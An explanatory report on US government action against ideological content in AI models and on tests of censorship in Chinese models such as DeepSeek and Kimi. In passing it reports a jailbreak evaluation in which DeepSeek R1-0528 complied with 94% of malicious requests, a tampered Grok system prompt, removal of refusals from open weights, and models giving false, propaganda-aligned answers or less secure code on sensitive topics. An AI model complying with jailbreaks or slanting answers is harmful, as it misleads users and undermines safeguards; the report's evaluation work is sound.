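# US government action against ideological content in AI, and the comparison with China

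## What the US government did in 2025, and how political content gets into a model

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that generates text in answer to prompts. Its answers often carry ideological content, meaning political or moral judgments, whether the developer put them there on purpose or the model picked them up from its training data. In 2025 the US government began to treat such content as a risk in its own right, in Chinese models and in American ones. Officials mostly spoke of "ideological bias", and no US document defines the phrase exactly. Three measures set the policy:

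- On 16 April 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report accusing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of, among other things, bending its chatbot's answers to suit the party. The report binds nobody.
- On 23 July 2025 came the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), with 103 recommendations by the count in the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It is addressed to federal agencies, and companies feel it only through what those agencies then do.
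- On the same day President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under it, in the summary of the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), every federal agency must buy only LLMs that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. It binds agencies as buyers, and developers only if they want the government as a customer.

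A White House budget office memorandum of December 2025 and a standard contract clause in force since October 2026 later turned the order into working rules. None of these measures dictates what a company may offer to the general public, whereas Chinese law does so by requiring generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Some commentators say that Washington is now copying the Chinese approach.

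### Where political content enters a model

Developers train an LLM in stages and then build a service around it. Political content can enter or be removed at four points in this process.

Political content can first enter a model through its training data. A developer collects an enormous amount of text, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word. Opinions and framings that recur in the text become more likely in the output, even if nobody intends this. If censors have removed a subject from a country's websites, a model trained on those websites will reproduce the gap. A developer can also deliberately influence the model at this stage by adding some sources and dropping others.

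A model that only predicts text makes a poor assistant, so the developer then uses post-training to shape how it answers. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some developers have another AI model do the marking, based on written principles. Whoever writes the raters' instructions can explicitly specify what position answers should take on abortion or Taiwan. Where the instructions don't settle a question, the raters' own opinions affect the result. Many of a model's refusals also come from post-training.

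The system prompt is the hidden standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. It is easy to change, and changes take effect at once, without retraining. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt.

Filters on the output come last. These are separate programs that leave the model unchanged. They check an answer before or while the user sees it, and block or replace it if it touches a forbidden subject.

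Anyone can download an open-weight model. The download includes the effects of training data and post-training, which are in the weights, but not the system prompt or filters, which belong to the original company's service. Tests of DeepSeek's own app and of its weights on an American server can therefore give different results. Someone who downloads the weights can also train them further, which can weaken or remove a slant the first developer left in.

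### Design or accident, silence or slant

Much of the later argument depends on whether a developer designed a slant or the model absorbed it. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts bias into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive kinds, and adds that each can occur "in the absence of prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent". Political slant can arise in the same ways, for example from a skewed sample of text or from raters who happen to agree with one another.

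The White House had both deliberate and unintended bias in view but did not separate them. Under its plan, archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, federal agencies should deal only with companies that keep their models "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". "Top-down" bias comes from a decision by someone in charge, but "objective" is a much broader requirement, because a model can fail to meet it without anyone having decided anything.

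The two are hard to tell apart from outside because a tester sees only the model's answers, and the same answer can have either origin. Proving that an answer was designed usually takes other evidence, such as a leaked system prompt or the instructions given to raters. The White House acknowledges part of this difficulty elsewhere in the same plan, saying that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output.

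In some cases, a developer tunes a model deliberately but gets results it did not intend. In early 2024 Google's Gemini drew historically false pictures, including some that showed Nazi-era German soldiers as people of color. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The episode comes up often in the American debate, and the lawyer Gary Rinkerman uses it to introduce the bias measures in the Action Plan.

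A refusal also differs from a false or one-sided answer. When a chatbot declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, the user learns that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a fluent answer that repeats an official version gives no such warning. Refusals are also easier to test for, because counting them is fairly mechanical. A tester needs agreed facts to count false answers, and a view of what a balanced answer would contain to count one-sided ones, since every sentence in a one-sided answer may be true. The Action Plan assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that evaluates AI models, to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", which covers both refusals and false or one-sided answers.

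### The NIST framework

The new policy targeted the framework in which NIST made its point about unintended bias. NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce, best known for measurement and technical standards. Congress directed it in a 2020 law to write AI guidance, and it released the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) in January 2023. More than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview.

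NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a method for finding and handling risks. It has four parts, called functions. Under Govern, an organization sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under Map, it works out what an AI system is for and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it decides what to do about the results, including whether to go ahead at all. NIST wrote the framework for anyone who designs, deploys, buys or uses AI, so both a bank that buys a loan-scoring model and the firm that built the model could use it. AGORA's policy archive entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, classes it as mainly for the private sector. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that it is voluntary and non-binding. Its influence comes from giving companies, auditors and officials a common list of things to check.

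### The instruction to revise it

Some months before the plan, the administration had started to change what NIST's partners look for. In March 2025 NIST issued new instructions to outside scientists who worked with its AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI that June. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and dropped the development of tools for authenticating content, tracing its origin and labeling synthetic material. By April the president's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay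 of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025), an article for the regulatory news service MLex.

In July, the White House published a plan that instructs NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan gives no separate reason for this instruction. The instruction is in a passage on free speech and American values, which begins by saying that developers should build AI systems with free expression in mind and that government policy should not get in the way. The passage also says that AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

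The framework contains little of what NIST is supposed to remove. The words "misinformation" and "climate" do not appear in the running text of the 2023 document. The closest material is a few environmental items. NIST mentions the energy demands of heavy computing and the harm AI development does to the planet, and under Measure 2.12 it expects organizations to assess the environmental impact of training a model. NIST could keep all of this under a literal reading of the instruction.

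NIST's framework mentions diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) by name twice. An appendix lists DEI experts among the many people who might help to design a system, and the phrase also appears in the heading of a category, Govern 3: "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes are prioritized" whenever an organization maps, measures or manages AI risks. Under that heading, Govern 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, and NIST's examples of diversity include disciplines and experience as well as demographics. NIST justifies this on practical grounds, arguing that diverse teams bring hidden assumptions into the open and so notice problems that others miss. Govern 3.2, which covers the division of roles between people and AI systems, shares the heading but has nothing to do with DEI, so NIST will have to rewrite the category rather than delete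 it. Several other passages recommend demographically diverse teams without using the phrase, and a revision that kept them would comply with the wording of the instruction more than with its evident purpose.

NIST addresses misinformation in a companion document, the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other media. One of the risks it lists is "information integrity", which includes the use of such models to spread falsehoods on a large scale. It is unclear whether the order to delete misinformation covers the Profile. The White House named only the framework. The notice of revision on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page refers to "AI RMF 1.0", and the Profile is listed further down the page with no such notice. If NIST leaves the Profile alone, the order will remove almost nothing, but if it includes the Profile,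 it could remove or rewrite an entire category of risk.

### Truth-seeking without misinformation

Critics saw a contradiction. At the signing, Trump promised that the government would deal only with "AI that pursues truth, fairness and strict impartiality" (Michigan Public, 2025). On the same day, his administration told its standards agency to remove mentions of misinformation from the framework. Brookings, a Washington think tank, compared the combination of this edit and the ban on "top-down ideological bias" to top-down censorship. The digital-rights group EFF objected that the plan also targets measures against racial and gender bias in models, a problem developers have struggled with for more than a decade.

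The two policies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they concern different things. A buyer who asks for truth-seeking wants the model's own answers to be correct. NIST covers that under accuracy, which the instruction doesn't change. Misinformation, as the Profile uses the term, is largely about what people do with a model, such as producing thousands of fake news items. A government could consistently want accurate answers for its staff and take no official interest in that kind of misuse. It would still be giving something up, and the March instructions suggest that the loss goes beyond vocabulary, since tools for tracing and labeling synthetic content were dropped at the same time. Some related work continued. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) described a program to test tools that detect deepfakes for use in court, which the Action Plan had encouraged.

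The administration's defenders argue instead that officials had come to use "misinformation" as a justification for policing speech. The Action Plan makes this point only in general terms, in its line about government policy and free expression. Trump had been more specific on his first day back in office, in an executive order that accused the previous administration of suppressing lawful speech under the guise of fighting misinformation, often by pressuring social media companies. The courts never settled whether that pressure was unlawful. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled only that the people suing lacked standing.

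The argument is only partly convincing as a defense of this particular edit. A voluntary guide gives no official the power to take down a post or punish a company. It could still indirectly lead firms that want to look responsible to suppress more content, because a federal agency has listed misinformation as a risk. But any official list of undesirable content raises that worry, and so does a federal request to reduce "ideological bias."

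### Where the revision stands

NIST had not finished revising the framework by spring 2026, and the March slides listed the revision as work still to be done. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework repeats the White House instruction and adds that a revised version is in progress. *Super intelligence* (2017) is NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, titled with the administration's new name for the technology. It still linked to the framework after an update on 30 September.

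The delay is not unusual. The White House gave NIST a part in more than 25 of the plan's actions, and by 27 August 2026 the Wilson Center could find a completed public result for only seven of the 103 recommendations. NIST had already planned a formal review, with input from the AI community, by 2028. The new version's number will give a first indication of how much NIST has changed, because under the agency's rules a light edit becomes 1.1 and only a major revision becomes 2.0.

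## The case against Chinese models: party narratives as a national security risk

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its app soon topped the US App Store. Three months later, in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the CCP argued that the app was a danger partly because of what it tells users. The committee wrote that DeepSeek, which millions of Americans use, covertly alters answers to fit party propaganda because Chinese law requires it. It said that automated filters erase some answers before they appear, and biases built into the model distort the rest. The committee concluded that Beijing was "embedding its Great Firewall into platforms Americans use every day", referring to China's internet censorship system.

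Part of the committee's argument doesn't depend on any particular answer from DeepSeek. The committee reasoned that Chinese rules let the authorities change how a company's AI behaves, and that outsiders cannot see how far they do so. It concluded that DeepSeek's outputs "must be assumed to serve Beijing's strategic interests".

Content was one of four findings about DeepSeek by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee also wrote that the app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company. It said DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have trained its model on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, in breach of their terms of use. It also cited an estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, including types the US restricts. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior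 Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, presented the findings together in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

One of the committee's two policy recommendations is mostly about export controls on chips, and the other is about preparing agencies for surprise advances in Chinese AI. Neither would have anyone test, label or correct a model's political answers. The closest item is a proposed ban on federal purchases of Chinese-origin models and on their use on government devices, which would exclude even a Chinese model with perfectly balanced answers. The committee justified the ban by national security and by China's strategy of winning market share with cheap open models. It raised censorship mainly to inform the public, noting that Congress had so far concentrated on data and security.

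### Where the 85% comes from

The committee gave one figure for censorship: DeepSeek reportedly alters or suppresses answers on topics the party considers sensitive "in 85% of cases". A footnote cites *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a blog post of 28 January 2025 by Webster, the head of Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models. Webster wrote questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, used AI-generated text to extend the list to 1,360 prompts, about 20 per topic, and sent them all to R1.

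R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Webster noticed that on sensitive subjects it often skipped this step and gave a stock reply in a strongly nationalistic tone, so he counted any reply without a reasoning section as censored. By that measure, 1,156 of 1,360 replies (85%) were censored.

The method is reasonable for finding stock replies, but it limits what readers can conclude from the figure. Webster chose prompts that the party was likely to censor, and he wrote that most of those that got through were not specific enough to China. Prompts more specific to China would have produced a higher figure. Some prompts were also requests for help with political action, such as getting around media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. Webster tested no American model in the same post, so there is no baseline.

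He also didn't check whether the replies were true. A reply that showed its reasoning and then gave a false account of Tiananmen would have counted as uncensored, so the test could have missed a lot of slant. DeepSeek's reasoning sometimes contains sensitive material that the final answer leaves out.

Webster reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models, rather than through a downloaded copy or DeepSeek's own app, which was what worried the committee. His result therefore did not reflect the app's filters, which make up half of the committee's account. The committee called the censorship "a calculated effort to expand the PRC's control over global information", but Webster guessed that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the censors.

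The claim grew as others repeated it, starting with the House Select Committee on the CCP, whose own press release said that "more than 85% of DeepSeek’s responses" are manipulated to suppress content on democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. The Taipei Times (2025) reported "up to 85 percent of responses", without mentioning sensitive topics in that sentence, and Taiwan News changed it to more than 85% of Taiwan-related content. Neither outlet's version matches the test. In August 2026, IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) still repeated the figure, correctly limited to sensitive prompts, for a model that was 19 months old.

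### The government's own measurements

Federal agencies were also testing Chinese models. In July 2025, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a government memo on the tests. The State and Commerce Departments were asking the models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions. Later that month, the Action Plan publicly assigned such work to CAISI.

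CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. It had compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 named R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American models. The political part of the evaluation had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

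The models repeated party narratives at low rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates for V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore at least four times that of its rivals in Chinese, but only about twice in English. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so the slant it measured was in the model itself.

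Other gaps in the same evaluation were much wider. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI listed both security flaws and censorship as possible risks to developers, consumers and national security, but its evidence on security flaws is much stronger.

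In December 2025 CAISI published a second political result, for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This time CAISI defined its measure, which it calls the "CCP alignment score". Each question has a list of party talking points, and the score is the average percentage of them that the model's answers agree with. Three invented questions show how it works:

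- On a question with four listed talking points, the answer agrees with one, which gives 25%.
- On a question with five, it agrees with none, which gives 0%.
- On a question with two, it agrees with one, which gives 50%.

The score is the average of the three, or 25%, even though two of the three answers contain a party claim. A model that accepted every talking point on one question in four, and none elsewhere, would also score 25%, so the score doesn't show how many answers contain propaganda. Taken literally, the definition gives zero to a refusal that repeats no talking point, although CAISI labels its chart as a measure of censorship. Ticong describes the September figures as shares of responses, but they are probably shares of talking points too, since CAISI refers readers of the Kimi evaluation to the earlier report for its method.

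Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and CAISI found little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against concluding from the 26% and V3.1's 12% that Chinese models are getting worse. The scores are not directly comparable because CAISI added questions and talking points between the two evaluations.

Some commentators say Chinese models are becoming more aligned with the party, but CAISI's published results do not support this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model". In August an article in Just Security said CAISI had found the same trend "across Mandarin, English, and other languages". But as of December 2025, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested was DeepSeek's R1-0528, released that May, so DeepSeek's later V3.1 was less censored. Kimi K2 Thinking was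 as censored as R1-0528 only in Chinese.

More recent results might show such a trend, but CAISI has not published any. According to another CNAS article (2026), it had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026. Only the two from 2025 measure political content. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated until then, on cyber skills, software, science, reasoning, mathematics and cost, but reported no censorship result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards, and also reports no censorship result. The most recent of the five, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking.

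### What other researchers found

Independent studies leave little doubt that many Chinese models censor. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, the political scientists Pan and Xu tested nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions. They had assembled the questions in June 2023, well before DeepSeek became an issue in Washington. According to a summary by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60% of the time and the Western models 0 to 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their answers were shorter. They also disputed the premise of the question, left out key information or invented facts. CEIAS also cites 2025 research that found party slogans in the answers of DeepSeek's R1 outside political contexts.

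The China Media Project (2025) agreed with CAISI about R1-0528. Using data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, it judged R1-0528 to be DeepSeek's most strictly controlled model up to then. On sensitive questions, the model consistently produced template replies with the government's standard framing.

Results from autumn 2026 are more mixed. *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (Jarvis AI, 2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and rated only 17 to 41% of the answers as balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Two weeks later, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some Chinese models criticize the government freely. Ozerov, who works for the model-testing company Vals AI, had put hundreds of questions to Chinese,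 American and other models in several languages. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and others had documented the violations extensively. The findings are compatible, because Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, was not among the three companies in Aleph Alpha's results, but they suggest that "Chinese models" is too broad a category for this purpose.

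These percentages differ so much mainly because the testers counted different things. Webster counted stock replies to prompts he expected to trigger them. Pan and Xu's 30 to 60% covers only refusals, while Aleph Alpha counted every response that was not balanced. CAISI's low scores come from counting individual claims.

### From a score to a threat

The committee was worried about Americans, most of whom write to chatbots in English. CAISI's English scores are 5% for V3.1 and 7% for Kimi K2 Thinking, on questions that testers chose because they were politically sensitive. People who want help with code or a cover letter will rarely raise these subjects. Nobody in the government has published a measurement of whether such answers change what users believe.

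The low English scores may not apply to the apps, though. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts. Their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The chatbots either refused to answer or carefully stated the official line. CAISI tested the weights without the company's service around them, which could explain part of the difference. If so, ordinary app users face a greater risk than CAISI's English figures suggest, and a greater risk than companies that run the weights themselves.

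Party narratives also appear in answers on subjects other than China. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service found DeepSeek fairly neutral on Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991 and on riots there in 2007, but increasingly ideological and evasive as the questions approached the present. According to CEPA, another Washington think tank, when DeepSeek was asked about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, it added without prompting that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". CEPA also cites an audit of only seven questions in which DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers about the war were largely accurate.

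American models score 2 to 3%. Some of that may be noise in the scoring, but the rest plausibly comes from training data. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's line when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intending it. Chinese models could have absorbed part of their slant the same way, so a gap between Chinese and English scores doesn't by itself prove that the slant was designed. The stock replies Webster found are better evidence of design, because a model is unlikely to learn from ordinary text to drop its reasoning on exactly these subjects.

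The scores also depend on who writes the list of narratives. CAISI built its private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, and its summary of the results doesn't identify who chose the talking points or judged them misleading. Some cases are easy to judge, such as a denial that soldiers killed protesters in 1989, but others require a political judgment. Ozerov acknowledges this in his definition of a "pro-China lean", which includes describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A true statement about poverty reduction could count under that definition. CAISI's measure is narrower if every item on its list is inaccurate or misleading, but outsiders would need to see the list to check.

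None of this rebuts the committee's point about control. A company under Chinese law could release a more slanted model next year or change its app overnight, regardless of today's scores. This argument is strong against using the app or adopting future Chinese releases, but weak against using a copy of the weights already on an American server, because DeepSeek cannot alter that copy.

The owner of such a copy may be able to remove the slant, but the evidence conflicts. CAISI itself notes that people can strip refusals out of open-weight models, though slanted answers may be harder to remove. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship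 in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT studied only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship did not carry over.

*Guided Intelligence*, from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, reports by contrast that developers who built on Chinese models consistently "struggled to remove embedded information guidance". Both results could be right. CTGT trained a separate model, intended for financial work, on DeepSeek's answers, whereas a developer who adapts a Chinese model starts from the original weights and any slant already in them.

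Political content can also affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the party probably considers sensitive. The result does not show that anyone intended this, but insecure code is a more concrete problem for a government buyer than a slanted history answer. A test limited to questions about Tiananmen or Taiwan would not detect it.

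## The case against "woke" AI: political slant as a defect the government should not buy

In July 2025 the White House made a similar complaint about American models in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The House committee had blamed DeepSeek's slant on a foreign government, whereas the order treats slant as a product defect that the government, as a careful customer, should refuse to buy.

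### The order's argument

The White House argues that AI will play a critical role in how Americans learn and get information, so they will need reliable answers. It says ideological biases or social agendas built into a model can distort those answers, and concludes that the government has an obligation not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". It accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate what AI companies sell to everyone else, so its order covers only what the government buys.

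DEI is the only ideology the order names. The White House calls it an "existential threat to reliable AI" and defines it broadly. The definition includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which is an accuracy problem by any standard. It also includes using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which scholars argue about.

The order gives three examples without naming the models. When users asked for pictures of Vikings, the Pope or the Founding Fathers, one model changed their race or sex, which matches the Gemini episode of early 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but complied for people of other races. The third example is a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

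Only the first example is plainly a factual error. The second is unequal treatment and the third is a strange moral judgment, and a model could do both while getting its historical facts right. The examples therefore support the broader argument that a public body should not pay for a tool that takes sides. The order depends on this argument because it requires neutrality as well as truth.

### What the two principles require

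Agencies may buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: LLMs must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and they have to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
- Ideological neutrality: LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". In addition, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs". There is an exception for judgments "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

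The word "intentionally" seems to exclude any slant that a model merely absorbed in training. The truth-seeking requirement has no such limit, so an accidental falsehood still counts against a model. The order's leading example is a borderline case under the intent test, because Google tuned Gemini on purpose but said it had not intended the false pictures.

The exception lets users ask for partisan material, so a speechwriter can request the strongest case for gun control. "Readily accessible" works more like a disclosure rule. The White House told its budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Read literally, this would let a developer build in a political view as long as users could easily find out about it. Such a model would hardly be a neutral tool, and the order does not resolve the conflict.

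### The OMB memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, 21 days after the 120-day deadline. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to put the principles into every new LLM contract. He left out the words "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle.

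Vought's memo relies mainly on paperwork. Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model (usually called a model card or system card), user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. If an agency thinks a use needs closer scrutiny, it can ask for more:

- system prompts, and the kinds of output that filters block
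- results of the vendor's own bias tests
- any training that took place outside the United States
- changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules

The last two items would be especially relevant to a Chinese model. Where practicable, agencies should not demand model weights.

National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. Agencies don't have to apply them to free open-source models or to AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

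Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that this lets vendors assess their own models. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) pointed out that the memo sets no minimum level of detail for model cards and does not require independent testing of LLMs. Companies can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Her objection that complaints go to the vendor, which decides what to do about them, is only partly right, because the memo also tells agencies to set up their own process for staff to report bad answers.

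Agencies could go further than OMB, and the Energy Department did. The clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) says that an AI system must not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This standard applies to the system's behavior, whether or not anyone intended it. Vendors must test for bias, using "prompt pairs" (matching requests from opposite political sides) where feasible. If a vendor fails to fix a problem within a set period, the department can withhold payment. The clause does not apply to the management and operating contracts under which contractors run the department's laboratories.

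### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use, so its standard terms reach much of the market. It issued a first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026 and gave companies two weeks to comment, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). It later extended the deadline to 3 April.

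The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in some ways stricter than the order. It included both principles and brought back DEI as the example of a dogma, but it omitted the exception for judgments that users asked for or could easily find. GSA could test a model with its own benchmarks without showing them to the vendor. A separate term would have banned foreign AI systems.

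After industry objected, GSA published a second draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The new draft capped what a vendor would pay toward removing a rejected system and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

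Vendors still argued that nobody can guarantee compliance with the principles. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that LLMs produce probabilistic answers and can never be perfectly accurate. It asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable" efforts instead, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). Resellers also often cannot change the models they supply. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes one trade group as writing that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

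This objection is strong against a guarantee of truth or neutrality but weaker against a duty to try, which is largely what GSA settled on. The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". It also requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty. GSA removed the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

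The part of the clause about testing still mentions ideology. The government "reserves the right" to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. It may also suspend use of an LLM "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. Vendors must still supply documents relating to the Unbiased AI Principles on request, although the clause no longer lists them.

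The reaction was mostly relief. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thought the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry, legal director of EFF, supported testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another civil liberties group, called the final text "a better balance" but thought officials could still use the word "objectivity" to pressure vendors. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA replied in general terms, saying it had clarified definitions and vendors' obligations. That doesn't answer McSherry, because the term she objected to was in the March draft and GSA kept it.

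GSA's final clause no longer requires neutrality, although the executive order still tells agencies to include terms requiring compliance with both principles. Agencies can add a neutrality requirement themselves. On 20 October the Pentagon issued three templates: one for choosing which disclosures to demand, one with wording for requests to bidders, and one with contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's memo makes compliance with the White House directives mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording.

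### One answer on affirmative action

Suppose an agency employee asks a vendor's chatbot whether universities should practice affirmative action, and the chatbot gives only the arguments in favor.

Under the executive order, the developer would have broken the neutrality principle if it had told its raters to prefer answers that support affirmative action and had not disclosed this. It would not have broken that principle if the model had picked up the view from its training data, because the developer would not have encoded it intentionally. The answer could still violate the truth-seeking principle if it got the law wrong, for example by implying that the Supreme Court had not ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. If the employee had asked for the best case for affirmative action, there would be no violation. The order instructs agencies, so the vendor faces consequences only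 through its contract.

Under the OMB memo, the employee reports the answer and the agency asks the vendor about it. The agency might request the system prompt and the results of prompt-pair tests, which would show whether the chatbot argues against affirmative action as readily as for it. Vought wants these contract terms to support termination if a vendor "refuses to take corrective action", so a vendor that fixes the problem should keep the contract. He does not say how many one-sided answers amount to a violation.

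Under the GSA clause, the agency can run its own tests and suspend the chatbot immediately, without showing that anyone intended the slant. The answer might count as "unsolicited ideological content", since the employee had not asked for one side. Terminating the contract for cause would be harder, because a single bad answer doesn't prove that the vendor failed to make reasonable efforts. If the agency did terminate for cause, the vendor would owe at most 25% of the value of the affected order toward the cost of removing the system, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

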